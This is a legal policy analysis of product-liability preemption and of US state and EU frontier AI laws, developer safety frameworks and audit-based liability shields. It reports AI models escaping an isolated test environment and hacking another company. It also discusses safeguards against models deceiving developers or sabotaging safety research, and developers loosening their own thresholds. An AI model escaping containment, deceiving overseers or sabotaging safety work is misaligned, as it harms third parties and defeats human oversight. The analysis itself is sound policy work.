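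The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review for medical devices. According to the Supreme Court, the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application. The FDA weighed a device's benefits against its risks and examined the proposed label. Once a device was approved, the manufacturer needed the FDA's permission to make any change to the design or label that affected safety.

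The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 include an express preemption clause that bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v Medtronic*, the court held by eight votes to one that a duty under negligence law is such a requirement. A jury that found the approved design negligent would in effect require a different one. Justice Scalia added that a jury sees the patient the device injured but not the patients it helped.

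A patient can still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal rules and state law provides damages for the violation. For example, a company that made its catheters from a weaker plastic than the FDA had approved could not rely on *Riegel*.

Devices that reach the market by an easier route do not get the same protection. In *Medtronic v Lohr* (1996), the FDA had cleared a pacemaker as substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Such reviews took an average of 20 hours. The Supreme Court allowed the claim over the pacemaker's design to go ahead because the FDA had compared the pacemaker with an older product but had not decided that its design was safe.

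*Wyeth v Levine* (2009) began when Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine and received an injection of Phenergan, a drug for nausea. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors had to amputate her right forearm. The label warned of this danger but did not tell staff to use a slower intravenous drip, which was much safer. A jury awarded her $7.4 million, which the trial judge later reduced because she had already settled with the clinic.

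Wyeth's defense was that the FDA had approved its label. The Supreme Court rejected this defense by six votes to three. Congress had enacted an express preemption clause for medical devices but not for prescription drugs. FDA rules also let a drug company strengthen a warning without waiting for approval. Wyeth could therefore have obeyed both federal law and Vermont's, and it produced no clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning. The court said that the manufacturer remained responsible for its label at all times, and that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs.

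Medtronic won because Congress had displaced state requirements for medical devices and the FDA had imposed specific federal ones on its catheter. Wyeth lost because Congress had not done the same for drugs and because the company was free to strengthen its label on its own. The thoroughness of FDA review does not explain the different outcomes, because the agency reviews new drugs thoroughly too. In *PLIVA v Mensing* (2011) the court blocked claims like those against Wyeth when they were brought against makers of generic drugs, which had to copy the original manufacturer's label and could not strengthen it on their own.

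The result in *Riegel* is hard on patients. Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, did not believe Congress had meant to take away injured people's right to compensation in a statute passed to protect them. She had a good point, because even 1,200 hours of review cannot reveal every defect in a device that doctors have not yet used widely. The majority answered that Congress had chosen the words of the clause and would have to be the one to change them.

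### Colorado and Texas

Colorado included ISO/IEC 42001 in a legal defence, but repealed that defence before any company could use it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers of "high-risk" AI systems, and businesses that used them ("deployers"), to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs or loans.

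A deployer had to maintain a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of ISO/IEC 42001, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework, or a comparable framework. If the deployer met this and the act's other requirements, such as impact assessments and notices to consumers, the court had to presume that it had taken reasonable care. Developers had a similar presumption if they met their own documentation and disclosure duties.

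The act also contained an affirmative defence for a company that had broken the rules. The company had to prove that:

- it had discovered and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review; and
- it otherwise complied with the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, with another recognised framework at least substantially equivalent to the act's requirements, or with a framework designated by the attorney general.

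Suppose an employer's recruitment software unfairly rejected older applicants. The employer could defeat a case brought by the attorney general if it found the problem in its own tests, fixed it and could show that it followed the right frameworks. A certificate would have helped to show that it followed the frameworks, but the employer would still have needed to find and fix the problem.

The presumption and the defence applied only to enforcement by the attorney general, so neither would have applied if a rejected applicant had sued under anti-discrimination law.

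The act was due to take effect in February 2026. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations, and when legislators could not agree on amendments in 2025, they postponed it until June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act* reports that industry kept opposing the act, that Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and that the federal government asked to join the lawsuit. The attorney general agreed not to enforce the act while the court considered xAI's request to block it.

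On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It requires companies to tell people when automated technology helps to make an important decision about them. If the decision is unfavourable, companies must also explain the technology's role and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) confirms that the new act drops the duty of reasonable care and the defence based on NIST or ISO/IEC 42001. The firm still advises companies to keep the programmes they built to qualify for the defence, because they are sound governance.

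Another law firm, Shook, Hardy & Bacon, argues in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* that losing the defence matters less than it appears. Companies certainly need it less now that the duty of reasonable care is gone.

The replacement also has a savings clause that preserves duties and remedies under other laws. Compliance with the new act "does not constitute a defense to" a breach of any other law, so a company that sends every notice on time can still face a discrimination or product liability claim.

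Enforcement may start later than January. *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (27 November 2026), from the law firm Moore & Van Allen, reports that Colorado has adopted its final rules and that xAI has 28 days from their adoption to ask the court to block the act. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

Texas's AI act is less closely linked to a framework, but it is in force. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. The act mainly prohibits intentional misconduct, such as building an AI system to encourage suicide or discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can bring a case over a violation, although other state agencies can impose sanctions afterwards. Penalties reach $200,000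 for a violation that cannot be cured.

Under the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, the court presumes that a defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it followed any framework. This presumption may have little effect, since most of the Act's prohibitions depend on intent rather than carelessness.

A separate provision protects a defendant that discovers its own violation. A defendant that does so through an internal review must also substantially comply with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The act does not name ISO/IEC 42001, though the standard would probably count. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* reads the framework condition as applying only to internal reviews, so a company that learns of a violation from testing or a complaint would not need to follow any framework to be protected.

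Colorado's defence required a company to discover and cure the violation, but the Texas provision mentions only discovery. Read literally, it protects a company that found a violation and did nothing to fix it. A court may well reject that reading, because elsewhere the act gives companies 60 days after a notice to cure a violation and document the changes they made.

Neither state's framework provision limits private negligence claims, which California's SB 813, Illinois's SB 3444 and proposals for federal preemption could affect.

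### Who decided how much protection is enough?

When compliance settles the question, the people who wrote the standard have made the decision that a court would otherwise make, and an injured person cannot later argue that the standard was too weak. This is easier to justify if a public body set or reviewed the standard beforehand, because someone with no financial interest in leniency has then considered the danger.

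The FDA reviewed the design and label of the catheter in Riegel. Ofcom writes the online safety codes, and Parliament can reject them. Private bodies write harmonised standards, but the Commission requests them and can refuse to give them legal effect. In each case a public body reviewed the product or could reject the standard, but this is a pattern rather than a rule of law. Ohio's legislature, by contrast, gave force to security frameworks from both public and private bodies, and did not require government approval of a company's security programme before a breach.

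It is not enough that a public body wrote the standard if the standard leaves the important decision, how much risk to accept, to the company. NIST, a federal agency, developed its AI framework with public consultation, but neither that framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 prescribes how much risk an organisation should tolerate. A legislature that names these documents has approved a method for managing risk, but nobody in government has approved the amount of risk a particular company accepts.

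Colorado's 2024 act reduced this problem. It defined the discrimination that companies had to avoid, limited its defence to violations that the company had cured, and allowed the attorney general to set further requirements by rule. But the defence depended on the "latest version" of the NIST framework, so NIST could have changed the conditions of the defence by revising the framework, without a vote in Colorado.

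An AI developer that writes its own risk thresholds has a weaker case for such protection than either manufacturer in the Supreme Court cases. Medtronic could not change its catheter without the FDA's permission, whereas Wyeth could strengthen its label without waiting for permission and lost partly for that reason. The developer can also tighten its thresholds at any time, and usually no agency has approved them.

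The best objection to requiring public review is that it takes too long. Developers release new models every few months, and an agency that spent as much time on each as the FDA spends on a device might always be reviewing old ones. Legislatures may reasonably want to reward companies that follow a decent private standard in the meantime. They can do that with a presumption that an injured person can rebut by persuading a court that the company's limit allowed too much risk.

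## Do frontier AI laws make a developer's own thresholds its legal obligation?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to follow their own frontier AI frameworks. A developer that breaks a promise in its framework may have to pay the state a penalty. But the developer decides what to promise, because none of the three laws sets a limit on acceptable risk. The European Union also lets developers write their own risk criteria, although its regulator can challenge them.

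### What California requires

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill would have required developers, before training a model, to write safety protocols and build in a way to shut the model down. It also would have required them to hire outside auditors every year. Newsom then convened a working group, and SB 53 followed from its report. According to the California Legislature's analysis, SB 53 was much narrower than SB 1047 and took a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

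SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that develop such models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in an archive of AI laws, these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and the response to serious incidents.

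One of the ten subjects is "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The company chooses these thresholds. It must also describe how it applies safeguards and how it reviews them when it decides whether to release a model, but no provision requires the safeguards to reduce the risk to any particular level.

The act uses casualty and damage figures to determine which risks the framework has to cover, but it does not prohibit a company from releasing a model that poses such a risk. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological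 or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

Suppose one developer promises special safeguards for any model that could help a biology student make a dangerous virus, while a second promises them only for a model that could run the whole project without a human. Both then release equally dangerous models that can help the student, and neither adds the safeguards. The first developer has broken SB 53 because it broke its own promise. The second has kept its promise and, if it has described its approach honestly, has complied with the act.

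Smaller harms fall outside the frameworks. If a chatbot's bad advice leads one user to take a fatal dose of medicine, the developer's catastrophic-risk thresholds do not apply, and the user's family would have to rely on other law.

### "Due care" without a duty

The legislature recognised that published promises might not be enough. It declared in its opening findings that its aim was transparency, but that collective safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. This sounds much like the duty of reasonable care in negligence.

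A finding explains why a legislature acted and does not normally impose a duty. SB 53's operative sections do not repeat the phrase, and its list of violations does not include carelessness, so following a careless framework is not in itself a violation. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

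The finding may still matter in a dispute over what the act means. If a developer argued that the legislature considered frameworks sufficient for safety, its opponent could reply that the legislature expressly said otherwise. New York's act contains almost the same finding, while the Illinois act has no findings.

California's penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for each one. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes. The act does not explain how to count violations, so a court might impose a larger total penalty for a long breach by treating it as several violations. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

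### A dispute over what a framework promised

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the accusation could become the first test of SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the company's first to reach the framework's "High" level for cybersecurity risk.

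The Midas Project argued that a model at that level needed safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It considered the safeguards necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

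OpenAI conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, did not find the framework ambiguous. OpenAI also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

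If the dispute reached court, a judge would have to decide what the framework required and whether the model met the condition. SB 53 excuses a false or misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but it does not excuse a failure to follow the framework on those grounds. OpenAI could therefore still be penalized for a sincere misreading, though perhaps less heavily.

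OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the passage before it released the model. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because, in his view, the act only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it, and change it when necessary instead of violating it. He somewhat understates the act's requirements, since a plan must address all ten subjects, but he is right that the company decides how strict the plan is.

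### New York's and Illinois's versions

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version closely follows California's law.

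Like California's law, the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". It requires a little more explanation, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act and may consider extra reporting and publication requirements. The office probably could not use that power to set a maximum level of risk, since the act contains no such limit to implement.

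Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the Illinois State Association of Counties' *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026). Parts of the act take effect in January 2027, but it does not require developers to have a framework or an audit until January 2028. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

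Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the section on frameworks. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the audit covers this too. The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and recommendations for better compliance;
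- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff responsibility for compliance and the authority to ensure it;
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed; and
- who took part, what conflicts of interest they had and how the auditor managed them.

The auditor must have access to all material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Developers may make auditors read sensitive material on their premises and restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and could hire a different one the next year if it disliked the findings.

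The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. This gives outsiders much more than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does, since they can read about the deviations and also see the thresholds in the published framework. But the auditor's basic task is the same as a certifier's, which is to compare what the company did with what it had committed to do. The act does not require the auditor to assess whether the thresholds are strict enough. The auditor must recommend ways to improve compliance, although a knowledgeable auditor is free to add that a threshold looks too high.

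| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Who chooses the thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for breaking one's own framework | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation |
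| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The New York and Illinois acts both state that they do not create a private right of action, meaning a right for individuals to sue over a violation. Someone injured by a model in either state would have to bring a claim under another law.

### Duties under other laws continue

Like Colorado's 2026 act, the Illinois act has a savings clause. Under section 30, its duties "shall not be construed to relieve any party" from duties under other law, and do not limit anyone's existing rights or remedies. New York has almost the same wording in section 1424 of the RAISE Act. California's version is in section 5(c) of SB 53, outside the chapter the act added to the state's business code, so a reader who looks only at that chapter will miss it.

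Suppose a developer fully follows its framework, but a model still causes a disaster because the developer left out a cheap safeguard. The attorney general could not seek a penalty for violating the framework. But injured people could sue for negligence if the developer owed them a duty of care, and the savings clause would prevent the developer from arguing that the framework law had replaced that duty. The developer could still offer its compliance as evidence that it took care.

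A savings clause cannot create a duty, so if negligence law did not make the developer responsible to the victims before the framework law, section 30 does not make it responsible now. Section 30 also does not prevent Congress from displacing the state claims, or a state from passing a separate law to shield developers that publish safety plans.

All three acts also let a developer meet some duties by following a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reports. Illinois treats the developer as complying with the whole act to the extent that it meets the federal rule, if the rule also requires outside audits. Even then, the developer is only "deemed in compliance with this Act", and section 30 still protects claims under other law.

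California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has already used general law against a frontier developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI that autumn. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) quotes him as saying that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" not to perpetrate or enable cyberattacks, including during testing.

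He sued on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. He wants the court to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices he considers risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified.

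A public nuisance claim does not depend on whether the defendant broke its own limits. If Bonta's claim succeeds, the court could order OpenAI to do more than its framework requires, and the order could cost the company more than a $1 million penalty. Bonta's allegations are unproven, and the court may decide that nuisance law does not cover this kind of conduct.

### The European Union lets a regulator challenge the criteria

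The EU's AI Act imposes a duty to mitigate risk that applies regardless of what the provider has promised. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level. They must also test their models, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Like the American laws, Article 55 contains no figure for acceptable risk.

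In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how providers can meet the duty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers Article 55.

Under that chapter, the provider sets the acceptance criteria in several steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks of its model. These must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
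2. For each risk it normally defines tiers, which are measurable levels based on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached.
3. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and justifies its approach.
4. It applies the criteria with a safety margin, to allow for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail.
5. It goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

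The fifth step is stricter than anything in the American laws, which do not require a developer to hold back a model whose risks it considers unacceptable. But the provider still decides, using criteria it wrote.

The provider must give its framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can ask for documents and evaluate a model itself. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request further mitigation, and can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its enforcement powers over these models took effect in August 2026.

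A provider therefore cannot prove compliance to the AI Office just by showing that it stayed within its own tiers. The AI Office could decide that the tiers were too lenient, or that the provider had not justified them. It would need technical evidence to do so, and the provider usually understands the model better. The AI Office also has no official figure to compare with the provider's criteria, so it may find it easier to challenge a missing test than a threshold that is somewhat too high.

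Under the code's own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Article 55 allows providers to rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that a provider complies. A signatory therefore has less protection than section 49 of the British Online Safety Act gives a provider that takes every measure in Ofcom's codes. A company that has not signed the code must show the Commission that it has another adequate means of complying.

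### Developers change their own limits

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The old policy had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might become less safe. The new policy relies more on published risk reports and on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work.

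OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI reasons that its safeguards prevent less harm if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere.

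The reason has some force, because a safeguard is worth less if it prevents less harm. But it applies only to harm that would have happened anyway. A second dangerous model may reach people who would not have used the first, or help them more effectively. In a negligence claim, a developer would also need evidence about the risk itself, not only evidence that its competitors were just as careless.

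A developer that relied on such a clause would not violate SB 53, because the clause is part of the framework it has to follow. It could also amend the framework, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days, and no official would have to approve the change or the justification. The act's wording leaves some doubt about which version applies before publication. A developer might claim that a looser threshold applied as soon as its managers adopted it, while the attorney general could answer that the developer must comply with the framework it has published.

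Anthropic has also separated its voluntary policy from its legal one. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) announced a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. A company that does this can publish ambitious goals in one document and put its enforceable promises in another. The attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy may also count as a framework, because SB 53 defines one by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and no court has settled the question.

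### The incentive to promise less

Once a state can penalise a developer for breaking its promises, each precise promise carries a legal risk. A developer's lawyers may prefer "we will consider additional safeguards" to "we will not release the model without them", because the first is very hard to break. This incentive to be vague is stronger under SB 53 than it is for internal safety rules in negligence claims, because under SB 53 a loose threshold does protect the company from a penalty for breaking its framework.

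Anthropic changed its policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the timing is weak evidence that the law caused the change. The company's stated reasons concerned competitors, the policy was officially voluntary, and developers had also revised their frameworks before any state could enforce them.

Publicity gives developers a reason not to loosen their thresholds. Customers, employees, journalists and rival companies can compare successive versions of a developer's framework, and the developer must explain any material change. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company could lawfully write that it was raising a threshold to keep up with its competitors, but it would risk breaking the law if it claimed that new research had shown the old threshold to be unnecessary when its own scientists had told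 it the opposite.

Employees may know when a justification is false. SB 53 protects staff responsible for critical safety risks when they report a violation of the act to the authorities, or when they report company activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. They can therefore report a danger even if the company has kept every promise in its framework. Illinois provides similar protection, but the New York act has no whistleblower provisions.

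Publicity works better when someone can punish a company for making a weaker promise. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers may read both frameworks and prefer the stricter one, but a person who might die in an attack that a model helped to plan has no contract to cancel. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Some redactions are clearly sensible, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses would help attackers, but they make it harder to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

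Developers sometimes have reasons to ask for stricter law. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called on California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development, though it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, head of an AI control company, who thought the proposal could protect the public and also make it harder for smaller companies to compete. A company that has already paid for a safeguard loses little if the law makes its rivals pay for it too. A common rule would also remove much of the competitive argument for relaxing a promise, because developers could not gain an advantage by leaving the safeguard out.

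The White House has chosen a voluntary approach. In September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on AI. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the document was described as a "statement of principles" under which the companies would voluntarily maintain "robust internal controls". The accord is unenforceable and does not make the companies' thresholds legally binding, but a frontier developer that falsely told the public it had these controls could still violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

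## Should audits or published safety plans protect AI developers from lawsuits?

None of the three state frontier laws prevents an injured person from suing an AI developer that kept every promise in its framework. Some developers and policy researchers think a developer deserves more protection if it submits to outside checks or publishes a safety plan. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered a defence to developers that satisfied a private certifier, but legislators removed the defence before passing the bill. In 2026, Illinois's SB 3444 offered protection to developers that followed their own safety plans, but the bill stalled. Congress could still block some lawsuits against developers by displacing state law.

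### California's first draft

Under State Senator Jerry McNerney's original version of SB 813, the attorney general would have approved private certifiers, called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Each applicant would have submitted a plan for checking AI models and applications. The plan would have had to cover high-impact risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that act on their own, and explain how the certifier would make sure developers exercised "heightened care".

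In return, certification would be an affirmative defence to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except a claim of intentional misconduct. The defence would protect everyone who used the certified product as well as its developer, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for an April hearing. In the staff's example, a company puts certified self-driving software in its cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover anything from the company or the developer, because neither meant to hurt anyone. The certifier might lose its approval, but that would not compensate the family.

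The staff also expected the defence to discourage companies from looking for danger. If a company investigated a certified product, found a fault and carried on, a court might decide that it had caused the harm intentionally, so it would be legally safer not to investigate. The staff concluded that the vetoed SB 1047 would have set a minimum for AI safety, whereas SB 813 would set a maximum, because developers would do just enough to keep their certificates.

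State supervision of the certifiers would have been weak. The attorney general would have had to approve at least one certifier, could not have changed a certifier's plan, and would have relied on each certifier to audit its own independence. The bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, estimated that only a handful of bodies were likely to qualify, including itself.

### Who pressed for the changes

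The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, argued that the courts did not need the defence because a developer could already tell them it had met a good standard. The group also argued that an injured person should not lose a claim because of a poor standard. A coalition of three advocacy groups also asked McNerney to remove the defence, warning that developers under commercial pressure could recklessly cut corners and still escape liability.

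Industry groups opposed the bill too, although it would have protected their members. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were too vague. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted California to build on the work of established standards bodies such as ISO. Both groups objected that industry would have too little influence over the certifiers.

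At the April 2025 hearing, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. Unlike the defence, the presumption did not protect companies that merely used the product, and a claimant could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found to contradict it. The protection would have been weak, because one expert's testimony that a reasonable developer would have done more might have been enough to overcome it.

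When the bill reached an Assembly committee in July 2026, it no longer contained the presumption. It instead proposed a state commission that would write voluntary safety standards for auditors to apply. The committee then added a sentence providing that an audit under one of these standards would be relevant to a legal claim but would not decide it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists this sentence among several amendments that responded to stakeholders, but does not attribute it to a particular stakeholder. The sentence matches what the Consumer Attorneys had argued the year before.

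The Chamber of Commerce objected to the commission, arguing that no seven people could understand AI safety in every industry from healthcare to transport. On 24 August legislators removed the commission and its standards, and made it explicit that audits were voluntary. The Business Software Alliance, a business-software trade group whose members include OpenAI, welcomed these changes in a letter the next day, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), but still opposed the bill.

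| Version of SB 813 | Effect of a certificate or audit on an injury claim |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeats the claim unless the misconduct was intentional |
| Agreed at the April 2025 hearing | Creates a presumption that the developer took due care |
| June 2026 | None stated |
| July 2026 amendment | Relevant, but not conclusive |
| Act signed in September 2026 | Relevant, but not conclusive |

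### What the final clause does

Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. A state agency has until January 2028 to decide which auditors qualify as "independent verification organizations". These auditors may charge the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

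The act, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides that an audit performed under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. Courts already treat standards in negligence cases in much the same way. The clause prevents a developer from claiming that an audit settles the case, and makes it hard for the plaintiff to argue that the audit is irrelevant. An audit could also help the plaintiff, because the clause applies whatever the auditor found.

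The Business Software Alliance feared that the clause would make voluntary audits compulsory in practice, because companies would buy them as protection against lawsuits. It asked legislators to add that choosing not to have an audit could not establish negligence by itself. They did not, though under the act, failing to meet a standard does not create liability by itself. The fear about audits seems exaggerated, since a claimant could already ask why a company had skipped a useful check, and the company could already answer that AI auditing was too immature to be worth the money. The Alliance also complained, rightly, that the bill did not explain how the state would decide which standards were "identified".

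A larger problem is that these audits may not assess whether a developer's thresholds were safe, which is what a jury most needs to know. The act defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. For SB 53, as in Illinois, the audit could check only whether the developer followed its own thresholds.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a June 2026 proposal from Anthropic for a more demanding kind of review. Outside evaluators would independently assess a model's catastrophic risks and publish any disagreement with the developer's assessment. A jury could learn much more from such a review.

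### How Illinois's SB 3444 would have protected a self-written plan

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms" without requiring a certifier or an auditor. A critical harm was an incident in which a frontier model caused or materially enabled the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model also had to contribute either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

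The developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a transparency report at release. Suppose a developer decides to add special safeguards only when a model could guide a complete novice through making a dangerous virus. The bill would have worked as follows:

1. The developer writes this threshold into its protocol and publishes a high-level summary. No official has to approve it.
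2. Its tests show that a new model cannot guide a novice, but gives substantial help to someone with a biology degree. The model is below the threshold, so the protocol does not call for special safeguards.
3. The developer releases the model with a report that summarises the tests.
4. A biology graduate uses the model to make a virus and releases it, killing 150 people.
5. The victims' families sue the developer and prove that a cheap filter would have blocked the crucial answers.

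If the developer owed the victims a duty of care, a jury applying ordinary negligence law could decide that a reasonable developer would have fitted the filter. Under SB 3444, the court would instead ask whether the developer had published and followed its documents, and whether it had been reckless, which usually means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. If it had only been careless, the families would lose, because short of recklessness the developer would have to meet only the threshold it wrote for itself.

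The families might try to prove recklessness using the tests, which showed that the model helped people with biology degrees. They would have a much harder case against a developer that had tested its model only on novices. The bill required a developer to describe how it tested for foreseeable critical harms but set no minimum for the tests, so a developer that learned less about its model could have been better protected.

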